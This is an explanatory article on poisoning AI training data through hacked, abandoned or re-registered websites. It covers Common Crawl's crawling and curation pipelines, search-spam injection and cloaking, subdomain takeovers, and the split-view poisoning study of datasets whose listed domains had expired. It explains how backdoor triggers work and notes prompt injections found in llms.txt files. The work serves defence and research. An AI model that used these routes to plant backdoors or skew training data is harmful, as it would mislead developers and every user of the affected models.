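# Hacked and abandoned websites as a route for poisoning AI training data

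## How does a web page become training data?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from very large collections of text, much of it from public web pages. The people who assemble such a collection, called a training corpus, copy billions of pages and use software to sort them because there are too many to read. They rarely know who controlled a page when they copied it. A stranger can gain control of a page by breaking into its website or by taking over a site that its owner has abandoned.

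Most security research on the subject has assumed that an attacker can alter training data, and has studied the damage that follows. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined whether an outsider could get material into a real dataset in the first place, and concluded that it was possible for ten popular ones. Planted text enters a dataset the same way as honest text, so it helps to follow an honest page first, such as one about winding a longcase clock on a small-town clock museum's site of a few dozen pages.

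That page would most likely enter a model during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Developers run trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words) through the model and adjust it to predict each next token. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the full training sequence for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen skills such as mathematics and coding, and then a short stage on long documents. Post-training then uses much smaller sets of worked examples, preferences and graded exercises to make the model follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

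Olmo 3's makers published its training data, which is unusual. Many commercial developers disclose little or nothing about theirs, so the figures below describe open corpora, and closed ones may differ.

### From the site to the archive

The museum would probably never hear from the company that trains on its page. Its server log is more likely to show a visit from CCBot, the crawler run by Common Crawl, a small nonprofit that Gil Elbaz founded in 2007 to give researchers and small firms web data that only large search companies had. *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024) reviewed 47 text-generating models released between 2019 and October 2023 and found that at least 30 had used some filtered version of Common Crawl's archive. Common Crawl supplied more than 80% of the tokens for GPT-3, the OpenAI model that led to ChatGPT.

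Common Crawl releases a new crawl roughly every month. It reported 2.16 billion pages in the October 2026 crawl. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) reports that the August crawl took two weeks and included pages from 33.1 million registered domains. About a third of that crawl's addresses, 0.7 billion, had not appeared in any earlier crawl.

A crawler that followed every link it met would soon fill up with spam, so Common Crawl ranks domains first. It keeps a database of known addresses, about 25 billion of them in August 2023, and gives each domain a score called harmonic centrality, which measures how easily one can reach the domain by following links from elsewhere. Common Crawl's *cc webgraph statistics* give the formula:

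H(v) = Σ 1/d(v,u), summed over every other domain u,

where d is the number of links on the shortest path between the two. If three sites link to the museum directly and ten more link to those three, the museum scores 3 + 10/2 = 8, before more distant sites add their smaller fractions. Common Crawl considers this harder to manipulate than PageRank, the measure associated with Google, which networks of fake pages can inflate by linking to one another.

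The score helps determine whether the crawler visits a domain and how many pages it collects. Addresses it has not fetched for some time gain extra points. Pages that seldom change, however, get fewer and fewer visits, as Common Crawl (2026) explained in a note on coverage.

Harmonic centrality depends on links alone. If the museum closed and someone else took over its address, the links from the tourist board and the local newspaper would still point there until someone removed them. Rankings also change slowly. Ostendorff (2026), in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, compared the ranks of hosts (individual site names, such as www.example.org) in one release of Common Crawl's link data with their ranks in releases up to about fifteen months later, and found correlations of 0.85 or more. The content of pages has little effect on what the crawler fetches. Across 5.65 million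 hosts, Ostendorff found a correlation of only −0.08 between how fully Common Crawl had fetched a host and the share of its fetched pages that passed a quality filter. This is by design, because Common Crawl set out to take a broad sample of the web for many uses.

Common Crawl's main crawl engineer told Baack that its share of the web is "very, very small", though nobody can give a firm percentage because the size of the web is unknown. The crawler collects only some of a site's pages. It also obeys robots.txt, a file in which site owners tell crawlers which pages to skip. Facebook and *The New York Times* have used this file to keep the crawler out of most or all of their pages.

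*Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano, 2026) addresses the narrower question of how the crawler samples its own pool of domains. Its model fits best if about 40% of those domains appear in every crawl and the rest appear only in some. A clock museum's site with a handful of inbound links is probably in the second group. If the crawler never fetches its page, no later step can add it.

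For each page it fetches, Common Crawl stores the server's full response in a WARC file and the plain text in a companion file. It keeps mostly HTML, the code of the page, rather than images or other media. Common Crawl says the WARC files cannot be changed once written.

### From the archive to the corpus

A raw crawl contains menus, error messages, pornography, spam and many copies of the same page, so developers first turn it into a corpus through a series of steps called the curation pipeline. Ettinger and colleagues started with 104 crawls, dating from 2013 to the end of 2024, and counted what remained as they processed them.

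| Stage of the Olmo 3 pipeline | Web documents left |
|---|---|
| Text extraction from 104 crawls | 252.6 billion |
| Rule-based and language filters | 38.7 billion |
| Removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| Removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| Removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| Final pretraining mix | 3.15 billion |

Extraction strips away the code and most of the navigation, and leaves the paragraphs about winding clocks. Filters then remove unsuitable pages. One drops pages whose addresses contain banned words, about 1% of the pool. Length limits removed about 40%, mostly through a crude rule that excludes very short and very long documents. Rules against too many symbols removed another 22%, and rules against repetition within a document removed 12.5%. A small classifier also estimates the language and keeps a page only if its score for English reaches 0.65, so a museum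 page in Dutch would be removed.

To remove exact copies, software computes a short fingerprint of each text and keeps one document per fingerprint. To find near-copies, it breaks each document into overlapping runs of five tokens and looks for pairs that share many runs. If A and B are the two documents' sets of runs, their Jaccard similarity is |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|, the number of runs they share divided by the number of distinct runs across both. The Olmo 3 team targeted pairs with a similarity above 0.80 and kept the most recently crawled document in each group. If a dozen crawls had captured the museum's page with small edits, one copy or a few would remain. A last pass cuts long passages that recur across the corpus, such as standard footers.

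The remaining pages then go through two more classifiers, one for topic and one for quality. The developers trained the quality classifier to tell ordinary web text from good answers, plain-language explanations and chatbot conversations, so a page scores well if it resembles one of those three. They discarded the lowest-scoring 40% within each topic and repeated the best material up to seven times.

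Apart from the address check, these filters test the text. Ostendorff observes that this is true of pretraining pipelines generally, with domain blocklists one of the few exceptions. No step checks whether the site still belongs to the people who built it. If an intruder added a well-written paragraph to the museum's page, it would face the same tests as the curator's own writing. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) measures how often planted comments pass such tests.

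Graf and colleagues report that a single archive, Common Crawl, supplied 97% of the documents available for Dolma 3, the Olmo 3 pretraining corpus, and 100% of FineWeb and DCLM, two other large open corpora. The 97% counts candidate documents, and Common Crawl's share of the tokens in the mix the developers trained on was lower, at 76.1%. Academic PDFs, which tend to be long, made up another 13.6% of the tokens, and computer code made up most of the rest.

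### Copies and lists

Common Crawl publishes copies of web pages, so anyone who downloads its August 2026 crawl gets each page as it was that August, even if the owner has since changed or deleted it. This kind of collection is called a snapshot dataset. Wikipedia's periodic copies of its articles are another example.

An index dataset is a list of web addresses, each with a caption or label. Each user has to download the content from those addresses. LAION-5B, a collection for training image models, lists about five billion image addresses with captions. The images total several hundred terabytes.

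Carlini and colleagues give storage, privacy and copyright as the reasons for publishing lists. Someone would have to pay to store and serve those hundreds of terabytes. Most of the pictures belong to other people, and distributing copies raises legal questions that a list of addresses largely avoids. Many also show private individuals. If the museum takes down a photograph of its volunteers, the listed address no longer leads to it, whereas a published copy would go on circulating.

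The drawback is that the list's makers and its users may see different things. If a user downloads from an address after the makers looked at it, whoever controls the address at the time of the download decides what the user receives, while the caption stays as the makers recorded it. With a snapshot, the content depends on who controlled the page when the crawler visited. If the crawler visited during the one week in 2016 when an intruder controlled the museum's site, the altered page remains in the 2016 archive long after the museum has repaired the original. Corpora that reach back to 2013, as Olmo 3's does, can include such copies.

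### How a page passes into other hands

The museum pays a company called a registrar to register its web address, or domain, for a fixed term, and then has to renew it. Carlini and colleagues compare this to a short lease. If the treasurer retires and nobody pays, the registration lapses, and in time anyone may be able to register the name and serve whatever they like from it, without hacking anything. Links, bookmarks and dataset lists still point to the address, and security researchers call the trust it keeps from its previous use residual trust. People already buy lapsed domains to exploit that trust, for instance to spread malicious software, take over email accounts or show advertisements, but how such a purchase can affect a dataset is a newer question.

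Intruders can also alter a site while its owner is still paying for it. They can get in through outdated software or a stolen password, then add text to existing pages or create new ones. A museum with one part-time webmaster may not notice for months. Carlini and colleagues excluded break-ins from their study, saying that they would only make an attacker's task easier.

Some pages accept text from strangers by design, so an attacker needs neither a break-in nor a lapsed domain. If the museum's site has a guest book or a comment section, visitors' text appears on the same page as the curator's. Graf and colleagues found that comments generally appear in the HTML that a crawler receives, so they can enter a corpus under the museum's address. The owner of a hacked site can clean it up, and the owner of a guest book can moderate it, but the previous owner of a lapsed domain no longer controls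 it and can do neither.

### Poisoning a model and misleading a chatbot

Data poisoning means deliberately placing material in training data to change what a model does. A wrong date posted by mistake on the museum's page is not poisoning. Models tolerate a lot of random error, but as Carlini and colleagues stress, a very small number of deliberate examples can make a model produce a mistake the attacker chose.

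A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. As a harmless example, a corpus might contain many passages in which a remark about marmalade always follows the invented word "quibblewick". A model trained on it might answer ordinary questions normally but bring up marmalade whenever a user typed that word. Testers who did not know the word would see nothing wrong. Poisoning can also work without a trigger, for instance by making a model somewhat more likely to favour one car maker over another in any conversation.

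Poisoning training data differs from misleading a chatbot that reads the live web. Many chatbots can run a search when a user asks a question and use the retrieved pages to write the answer. Text on a hacked page can distort that answer, but it leaves the model unchanged, and once the museum restores its page, the next search retrieves the correct version. In training, the altered copy may reach a model years after the crawl, and it affects users who never visit the museum's site. Repairing the page does not fix a model that has already learned from the altered copy. Graf and colleagues note that undoing the damage may require retraining from scratch.

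The same text can reach an AI system through both its training data and a live web lookup. In its July 2026 crawl, Common Crawl examined 584,107 files named llms.txt, which site owners write to describe their sites to language models. It reported that a few contained prompt injections, text posing as instructions to whatever AI system reads it. Whoever wrote the injections was probably targeting live chatbots, but the files are now in Common Crawl's archive too. A chatbot that repeats a false claim from a hacked page may have looked the page up a moment earlier, so such an incident is not, on its own, evidence that anyone has poisoned its training data.

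## How do hacked sites and injected search spam get into crawls?

Most people who plant text on someone else's website are trying to advertise. A search engine ranks a page partly by its site's reputation and the links that lead to it, and a new gambling site has little of either. *Operation Rewrite*, a report by the security company Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, on a campaign it uncovered in March 2025, explains that spammers use sites that already have a reputation because earning one takes time. In one of its examples, a government website in Southeast Asia appeared in Google's results for an illegal football-streaming service.

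A spammer could profit from the clock museum's site in two ways. Pages filled with phrases about slot machines may start to appear in searches for slot machines, and the hacked server can send anyone who clicks to a casino. Or the pages can link to the casino, which then rises in the rankings because a respectable site seems to recommend it. Links also help search engines find pages. Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, notes that Google's crawler is more likely to visit a site with many links pointing to it. Google has judged the quality of links since 2012, so a link from a university is worth more to a spammer than one from a page the spammer set up.

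The people behind this kind of search spam want search traffic and probably do not think about language models, so their spam is not data poisoning. But they have used the same route a poisoner would need, on a large scale and for years. Their campaigns are the best available evidence of how often strangers manage to put text on respected sites.

### Why the same pages can attract a research crawler

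Common Crawl has ranked domains by harmonic centrality since 2017. This score also relies on links, so the clock museum would keep its score if an intruder added pages about slot machines. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025), which documents a corpus drawn partly from Common Crawl, cites the claim that this method avoids spam better than earlier ones. The claim is plausible for domains that spammers register themselves, because few legitimate sites link to them, but the method doesn't help with a hacked university site, which keeps its existing links. Since the score also influences how many pages the crawler collects, Common Crawl may take more pages from the university than from an obscure site with the same spam.

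The crawler still needs an address for each spam page. According to *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Common Crawl finds addresses through links on pages it has already crawled, sitemaps (files in which a site lists its own pages) and news feeds. Spammers supply both links and sitemaps. Unit 42 found a script that gave Google's crawler a sitemap full of invented addresses. Elastic Security Labs, the research group of the software company Elastic, investigated a campaign in late 2025 in which most planted links led to other pages on the same hacked site and the rest to other hacked sites.

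A crawler that received those links could follow them from one hacked site to the next, and the links would also enter the data Common Crawl uses to compute its scores. It is unclear whether networks of hacked sites raise one another's scores in practice, and this depends on whether Common Crawl's crawler receives the links.

### What spammers add

The most direct method is to add whole pages to a site. web.dev's *Fix the gibberish hack*, a Google guide for site owners, describes hacks that build spam pages from a template by swapping in keywords. The site's original pages may look the same as before, so to detect the hack, its webmaster would have to notice pages that no menu links to. In the campaign that Elastic Security Labs studied, many of the linked pages did not exist until a search crawler requested them. The hacked server then fetched spam from the spammers' server and returned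 it as if it were an ordinary page of the site.

Other spammers hide text in existing pages. A page's code can tell the browser not to display a passage, or to place it far outside the visible screen. Visitors don't see the passage, but a crawler downloads it with the rest of the code. *Just Dork and Crawl* (Zagi, Digdo and Shalannanda, 2025), a study of gambling spam on Indonesian websites, found undisplayed text on 51.7% of hacked pages and off-screen text on 22.8%. One page contained the word "slot" 715 times. Common Crawl's WARC files would include hidden text of this kind.

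Some spam requires no break-in. Many sites repeat a visitor's search term on the results page, even when there are no results, and include the term in the page's address. A spammer can enter an advertisement as the search term and spread the resulting link. The link opens a page on the site's own domain with the advertisement in its title or text. In *Reflected Search Poisoning for Illicit Promotion*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2024) looked for such pages on Google, Bing, Baidu and Sogou over less than three months in total. They found about 11.9 million distinct advertisements, for goods and services such as drugs, stolen data and fake certificates, on 60,638 legitimate domains. A third of those domains were among the million most popular on the web, 1,144 belonged to government agencies, and 854 belonged to well-known educational institutions.

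Wu and colleagues consider these figures a lower bound because the search engines limited how many queries the researchers could make. The study measured search results rather than research crawls, but Common Crawl could collect the same pages if it found the links, unless a site's robots.txt file disallowed crawling of its search pages.

Spammers also fill in comment sections and contact forms automatically. *AkiraBot*, an April 2025 report by the security company SentinelOne, describes a program of the same name that advertised a search-ranking service and used OpenAI's technology to write a message suited to each site. SentinelOne estimated that the program had targeted more than 400,000 sites since September 2024 and successfully spammed at least 80,000. 404 Media, a technology news site, reported that the program's targets included comment sections.

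The 80,000 is not a count of pages with planted text, because a message sent through a contact form or support chat normally goes to the site's staff, where crawlers can't collect it. Crawlers can collect public comments, and Graf and colleagues detected comment sections on 3.4% of the 181,857 pages they sampled from a late-2025 crawl. Messages that differ from site to site are also more likely to remain after developers remove duplicates.

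Large organisations can also lose control of their subdomains. They often run parts of their websites on rented cloud services, each with its own name, such as tickets.example.org. If an organisation gives up the service but leaves the name pointing to it, a stranger may be able to take over the abandoned resource and publish under the organisation's name. *Cloudy with a Chance of Cyberattacks* (Frieß, Gattermayer and colleagues, 2024) reports 20,904 such takeovers, found in a three-year study that began monitoring 1.5 million cloud-hosted names in January 2020 and was following 3.1 million by the end. The victims included 31% of the Fortune 500, and one organisation lost control of more than 100 subdomains.

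Earlier researchers had expected attackers to use such names to spread malicious software, but search spam made up 75% of the abuse that Frieß and colleagues found. In the cases they first noticed, the front page displayed a maintenance notice, while the site contained thousands of other pages. Common Crawl scores domains, so spam on a forgotten subdomain may benefit from every link to the organisation's main site.

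### Cloaking

A website can return different versions of a page to different visitors. Every browser and crawler sends a short identifying text, called a user agent, with each request. Google's main crawler sends one that contains "Googlebot", and Common Crawl's contains "CCBot". Spammers can use the user agent to show search engines the spam and everyone else the normal page, a practice called cloaking.

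Sucuri, a company that repairs hacked websites, described such a case in *Google Sees Spam, You See Your Site* (2026). A customer's site looked normal to visitors, with no pop-ups or redirects, but its Google listings were full of gambling spam. Code on the server compared each user agent with a list of search crawlers. It sent crawlers on the list a page of gambling links with none of the real content, and sent the real site to people using ordinary browsers.

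Cloaked sites show spam to selected crawlers and the normal page to other visitors, so people assembling a corpus can't find the spam just by opening the page. Suppose a spammer hacked a clock museum's site and included CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, among those shown gambling text. Common Crawl would store that text under the museum's address, while the curator and any researcher who visited the live page would see only clocks. If the spammer left CCBot out, Common Crawl would store the clean page and the hack would leave no trace in the corpus. Whether cloaked spam gets into training data therefore depends on which crawlers the spammers choose.

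### Which crawlers receive the spam

Several security companies have published the conditions that spammers used. Four of the reports concern malicious add-ons for IIS, Microsoft's web server software. ESET, a Slovak security company, investigated a group it named GhostRedirector, whose add-on altered pages only when the request came from Google's crawler. Unit 42, Cisco Talos and Elastic Security Labs investigated groups that used a family of add-ons called BadIIS. Elastic attributes the campaign it investigated to the group that Cisco Talos had described a few months earlier.

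Sucuri's *Malware Intercepts Googlebot via IP-Verified Conditional Logic* describes a stricter form of cloaking. A user agent is easy to fake, so the hacked site also checked whether the request came from a Google IP address. A researcher who faked Googlebot's user agent to look for spam would have seen the normal site.

| Investigated by | Who received the spam | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|
| ESET | Googlebot | At least 65 servers |
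| Elastic Security Labs | Crawlers of Google, Bing and the Korean search engines Naver and Daum | More than 1,800 servers |
| Unit 42 | Crawlers of Google, Yahoo, Bing and some smaller search engines, including Vietnamese ones | No count |
| Cisco Talos | Googlebot in one version; crawlers of Google, Bing and Chinese search engines in another, with variants that also replaced pages for human visitors | No count |
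| Sucuri, gambling links | A list of search crawlers that included Googlebot, Bingbot and Baidu's crawler | One customer's site |
| Sucuri, address check | Google's crawlers at Google's own network addresses | Five sites |

None of these reports mentions CCBot or an AI company's crawler, such as OpenAI's GPTBot. Sucuri gives only three examples from the list in its gambling case, so CCBot could have been on it, but there is no evidence that it was. Under the other conditions, most of these hacked sites would have given CCBot the clean page. Although the campaign Elastic described involved 1,800 servers, the number that were sources of spam in Common Crawl could be close to zero.

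Spam is more likely to get into a crawl if the hacked site shows it to more kinds of visitors. Some of the variants that Cisco Talos found replaced the home page, or every page on the server, for both search crawlers and human visitors. CCBot would presumably have received the replacement too. Cisco Talos saw new activity from the group between August 2025 and early 2026, so these techniques have not disappeared.

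The Indonesian study gives better evidence because Zagi and colleagues found suspicious pages through Google but fetched them with their own crawler, which received gambling text from 346 of them. If a page had shown spam only to Google, their crawler would have received a clean page and they would have counted it as a false alarm. The spam they confirmed was therefore mostly available to any crawler that downloaded the page, probably including CCBot. The exception is pages that redirect visitors elsewhere, which may leave little or no spam text on the hacked site itself. The study found redirects on 28 pages.

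AI companies' own crawlers are harder to assess. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies running commercial crawlers don't publish what they fetch or store. Google and Microsoft run search engines and also build AI models, so spam meant for Googlebot or Bingbot could reach a training corpus if the companies reuse pages they fetched for search. The campaign reports do not investigate whether this happens. Indirect evidence, such as the spam phrases in the vocabulary of OpenAI's GPT-4o, does not show which crawler collected the text.

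A hacked domain may appear in Common Crawl without its spam, so researchers have to read the stored pages to find out whether the spam was captured. Zhang and colleagues checked eight web addresses that had not been hacked, but where opponents of AI openly served computer-generated text to waste crawlers' time or spoil training data. They looked up each address in Common Crawl's index, then downloaded and read every archived page. Only three of the eight addresses had any generated text in the archive. Among the other five, one blocked AI crawlers, one had returned only messages about too many requests, and one assembled its text in the visitor's browser, so Common Crawl had stored the page without it.

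### How common are hacked pages?

Researchers have counted hacked sites on the live web and spam in training corpora, but apparently no one has published a count of hacked pages in Common Crawl, FineWeb or C4 (an older corpus made from Common Crawl).

The live-web figures come from very different methods, and most are minimums. In the Indonesian study, a monitoring tool searched Google every two hours for nine gambling terms on Indonesian domains between 27 May and 25 June 2025. It found 453 pages. After removing false alarms and pages that failed to load, Zagi and colleagues had 346 hacked pages on 147 websites, of which 65 were academic and 39 governmental. The false alarms were often innocent matches, such as "between" in the search for "bet". The study does not measure what share of Indonesian sites were hacked, because it started from pages that Google already associated with gambling.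 It could also have missed spam that used other words.

ESET combined detections from its security products between December 2024 and April 2025 with a scan of the internet in June 2025. Most of the 65 servers it found were in Brazil, Peru, Thailand, Vietnam and the United States. Elastic Security Labs found its 1,800 servers by tracing links the spammers had planted. Of these, 46.1% were in China and 35.8% in Vietnam, and about 8% of the victims were government bodies. One server can host many websites, so neither figure is a count of sites. Both figures are very small compared with the 33.1 million domains in Common Crawl's August 2026 crawl, but each covers only one campaign.

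The larger totals cover cases where spammers did not need to alter the organisation's main site. Wu and colleagues' 60,638 domains involve pages that a site generated from a search term, and Frieß and colleagues' 20,904 takeovers involve subdomains that an organisation had abandoned.

Counts of bad pages in corpora have the opposite weakness, because they measure what the text is like but not how it got there. Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026), in *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, examined the Slovak part of FineWeb2, a collection of corpora in more than a thousand languages built from Common Crawl. The Slovak part contains 26.5 million documents from 96 crawls between 2013 and 2024. They had an AI agent look for systematic faults and write a rule to find each one, then asked a native speaker to judge a sample of the documents each rule selected.

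The largest fault was a farm of 1,408,437 machine-generated pages, or 5.32% of the corpus, which had passed FineWeb2's filters. It supplied 38.7% of the Slovak documents in one crawl from early 2023. The farm used subdomains of firebaseapp.com and web.app, both part of Google's Firebase hosting service. Anyone can open an account there, so the spammers probably didn't need to hack any sites. The case still shows how much spam can enter a smaller language's corpus through subdomains of a respected domain.

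The same audit found a network of pornographic doorway pages, which exist mainly to pass visitors on to other sites. These made up 0.20% of the corpus, or roughly 52,000 documents, and the native speaker rejected all 20 in the sample. Doorway pages are a common product of hacking, but spammers also publish them on their own domains, and the count does not separate the two. Pornographic spam as a whole fell from 0.53% of documents in older crawls to 0.06% in the eight most recent. Šuppa and colleagues also report an advertising widget that appeared on many unrelated sites. The widget looks more like injected spam than anything else in the audit does, although site owners may have installed it themselves.

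Broader surveys are even less specific about origin. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) used a language model to classify 3 million pages sampled from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. It labelled 4.1% of the Common Crawl pages as toxic, compared with 2.11% for C4 and 3.9% for FineWeb. The Common Crawl total included 2.2% for sexual content and 0.82% for illegal activities. This method would put a legal pornography site and a hacked school site full of pornographic links in the same category. For HPLT, participants read automatically cleaned documents in the languages they spoke, 22 in all, with 50 documents per language from each of four groups of crawls. In most languages, around 0–3% of the documents were pornographic. A sample of that size could easily miss spam as rare as the Slovak doorway pages.

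A direct count would be feasible. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* searched about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 crawl, 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts, for prompt injections, and the same data could be searched for gambling or pharmacy spam. Most of the work would be distinguishing a hacked museum site from a casino's site or a news article about casinos. Wu and colleagues mention earlier research on search results that did this by comparing a suspicious page with the usual subject of its site. A page about slot machines would be a strong sign of intrusion on the clock museum's domain, but not on a casino's.

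## How does an expired domain let a stranger change a dataset?

Someone who registers a lapsed domain can swap the pictures that an index dataset lists there for as long as they pay the yearly fee, without the risk a hacker faces that the website's owner will notice. Carlini and colleagues named this split-view poisoning, because the dataset's makers and its later users see different things at the same address. They posted their study in 2023 and published the final version in 2024 at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference.

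Suppose that in 2021 an image dataset lists the address of a photograph on the clock museum's site, with the caption "walnut longcase clock". The museum closes the next year and its domain registration lapses. A stranger registers the domain and puts a picture of a teapot at the photograph's old address. Anyone who then downloads the dataset gets the teapot picture with the caption "walnut longcase clock", although the published list has not changed.

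Carlini and colleagues write the list as N pairs (urlᵢ, cᵢ), where cᵢ is the caption or label for the i-th address. The dataset's makers looked at that address at time tᵢ, and a user fetches it at a later time tᵢ′. The user's software normally does not check whether the content has changed in between.

The study assumes an attacker with modest skill, little money and no inside knowledge, only the published list. This attacker cannot edit captions or add addresses, but doesn't need to know when anyone will download the dataset, because every download after the attacker buys the domain includes the new content. Copies downloaded earlier are unaffected.

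### Trust that outlives an owner

Security researchers knew about the underlying problem well before anyone connected it to training data. In *Domain-Z*, Lever, Walls and colleagues (2016) introduced the term "residual trust" and argued that this trust was the common cause of several security problems that people had treated as unrelated.

In one of their cases, Benedictine University kept its own domain, but some of its name servers were under another domain, whose registration expired in 2012. Name servers tell browsers and mail programs where to find a site. A search-marketing company bought the expired domain, and its servers answered every query with the address of an advertising site. The university's other name servers still worked, so only some of its web and email traffic went to the wrong place.

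Another case is closer to an index dataset. Many users of Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, had added an unofficial site to the list of places their computers fetched software from. The site's operator moved to a new domain and later let the old one expire, and someone unknown to the Debian community registered it. The old address was still on users' lists, so the new owner could have offered their computers altered software. Debian's maintainers had to ask users to remove the address by hand.

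Lever and colleagues also found that 27,758 domains, about 8.7% of those that had appeared on public blacklists since 2009, were listed only after they had expired and changed hands. They counted 784 such cases from 2009 to 2012 and more than 9,000 in 2014 alone.

A domain can stay useful to an attacker for years after its owner abandons it. *What Gets Measured Gets Managed* (2025) cites an analytics service that closed in 2014. Someone later registered its expired domain and used it to serve code that steals credit card numbers. A 2022 report found that the code had affected more than 40 online shops, whose pages were presumably still loading a script from the old address. Miramirkhani and colleagues (2022) note in *Domains Do Change Their Spots* that visitors to a re-registered domain range from people browsing the web to automatic system updates.

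For domains with common endings such as .com, the registrar must try to notify the owner twice before the registration expires and once afterwards. It then deletes the domain, usually within 45 days, and the owner has another 30 days to recover it at a higher price. Five days after that, anyone can register it. These warnings often don't reach the owner because the contact details are out of date or the contact email address uses the expiring domain.

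Re-registering lapsed domains is now routine. Infoblox, which sells domain-name security, observed new owners registering about 65,000 of them a day in the first half of 2026. These domains made up nearly a fifth of all new registrations under general endings such as .com. Most buyers probably have no interest in datasets, but any of these domains could be on a published list.

How long a stale link survives depends largely on how often someone checks it. In *Zombies in Alternate Realities*, Valapu, Jonker and colleagues (2026) searched systems that rely on domain names for links that remained valid after the domain's ownership had ended. They found such links in about 3% of web certificates for newly created domains. Browsers use these certificates to confirm they have reached the right site. The share was 15% in Maven Central, a public store of Java software, and 24% among domain names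 that owners had recorded on a blockchain to identify their cryptocurrency wallets.

Certificates expire, so their stale links eventually disappear. Maven Central and the blockchain record check ownership once, when someone creates the link. A newer version of the wallet service checks every time someone uses a name, and it had no stale links. An index dataset resembles Maven Central because its makers visit each address when they compile the list, and the entries don't expire.

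### How much data was on lapsed domains?

Carlini and colleagues counted a domain as expired if the internet's naming system had no record of it. They looked up every domain in each dataset from two data centres far apart, in May 2022 and again in August, and required all four lookups to fail. This reduced the chance of mistaking a temporary fault for an expired registration.

Lever and colleagues point out that a failed lookup shows only that a domain has no records, and that somebody may still hold the registration. Carlini and colleagues therefore counted a domain as buyable only if it had expired and at least one registrar was offering it for sale in August 2022. They left out domains that squatters were holding for resale, because buying from a squatter is often slow and expensive.

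The table gives the figures from the final version of the paper. The three oldest datasets pair photographs of faces with names, and the others pair images with text from the web. The three LAION lists from 2022 together make up LAION-5B.

| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Downloads a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | ≥ 0.32% | ≥ 15 |
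| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | ≥ 0.61% | ≥ 7 |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | ≥ 0.17% | ≥ 3 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | ≥ 0.08% | ≥ 29 |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | ≥ 0.12% | no figure |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | ≥ 0.05% | ≥ 10 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | ≥ 0.10% | ≥ 5 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | ≥ 0.01% | ≥ 7 |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2,266 | 0.55% | ≥ 0.02% | ≥ 4 |
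| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1,272 | 0.37% | ≥ 0.02% | ≥ 2 |
| MMC4-FF | 2023 | 375 | 0.14% | ≥ 0.01% | no figure |
| Falcon RefinedWeb | 2023 | 276 | 0.24% | ≥ 0.02% | no figure |
| OBELISC | 2023 | 353 | 0.09% | ≥ 0.01% | no figure |

For LAION-400M, 0.71% is about 2.9 million images. Someone with $1,000 could have bought control of only part of that, because some of the expired domains were not for sale and others would have exceeded the budget. At Google Domains' July 2023 prices, an attacker could have bought control of at least 0.01% of each dataset for at most $60 a year. Earlier poisoning experiments on this type of model had often needed about that share, though the amount required depends on the attacker's goal.

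Older datasets tend to be more exposed, since more of their domains have had time to lapse. PubFig, from 2010, had 6.48% of its images on expired domains, while the three datasets from 2023 had between 0.09% and 0.24%. COYO-700M, however, came out a year after LAION-400M but had about twice the share on expired domains.

Even a brand-new list can be out of date. Carlini and colleagues checked COYO-700M on 30 August 2022, the day it was released, and found that an attacker with $1,000 could already have bought the domains behind 0.1% of its images. Its makers had spent nearly a year collecting the data, so some of the domains they visited first had lapsed before they published the list. Anyone who bought those domains could have substituted images even for people who downloaded the dataset on its first day.

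### Who still downloads old lists?

A swapped image does no harm if everyone who wants the dataset already has a copy. To find out whether people were still downloading these datasets, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each of the ten datasets that existed when they began, and recorded every request the domains received. In *Practical poisoning of machine learning models*, a 2023 conference talk, Carlini said the purchases gave the team control over 0.01% of each dataset.

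The server ran for twelve months from August 2022 and received about 15 million requests a month, or six every second. Much of this traffic had nothing to do with datasets. Search engines still crawl old domains, and people still follow old links. The researchers therefore applied two tests to the requests from each network address over a period of time:

- **Recall:** the address had requested at least 90% of the dataset's images that the researchers controlled, including at least one from each of the six domains.
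- **Precision:** at least half of its requests to the researchers' domains were for images in that dataset.

A general web crawler would usually fail at least one of these tests. It might request many other pages on the same domains, which fails the precision test, or find only a few of the images, which fails the recall test. For CC-3M, the server logged requests from 2,401 network addresses. Of these, 2,007 passed the precision test, 70 passed the recall test, and 64 passed both.

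The order of the requests supported this interpretation. The lists are in random order, yet most of the visitors that passed the tests requested the images in the order of the list. It is hard to think of another reason for a computer to visit six unrelated domains in that sequence. Also, 77% of all traffic to the domains had the same unusual user agent, a 2020 version of Firefox. The most popular tool for downloading these datasets, img2dataset, sends that user agent by default. Some visitors finished downloading Conceptual 12M in a few hours, and others took weeks.

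Over six months, the researchers counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. The true number is probably higher, because the recall test would have missed anyone who spread a download across several network addresses. It would also have missed the many people who use a smaller dataset made from one of the big lists. LAION-Aesthetics, for example, consists almost entirely of images from LAION-2B-en. The log does not show what users did with the images, so nobody can say how many of these downloads led to a trained model.

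The researchers took care not to poison anyone's data. Their server returned a "not found" error for every image request. The standard download tools skip images that return this error, so users ended up with the same images as if nobody had bought the domains. On each domain's front page, the researchers explained the study and offered to return the domain to its former owner, but nobody got in touch.

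### Had anyone already done it?

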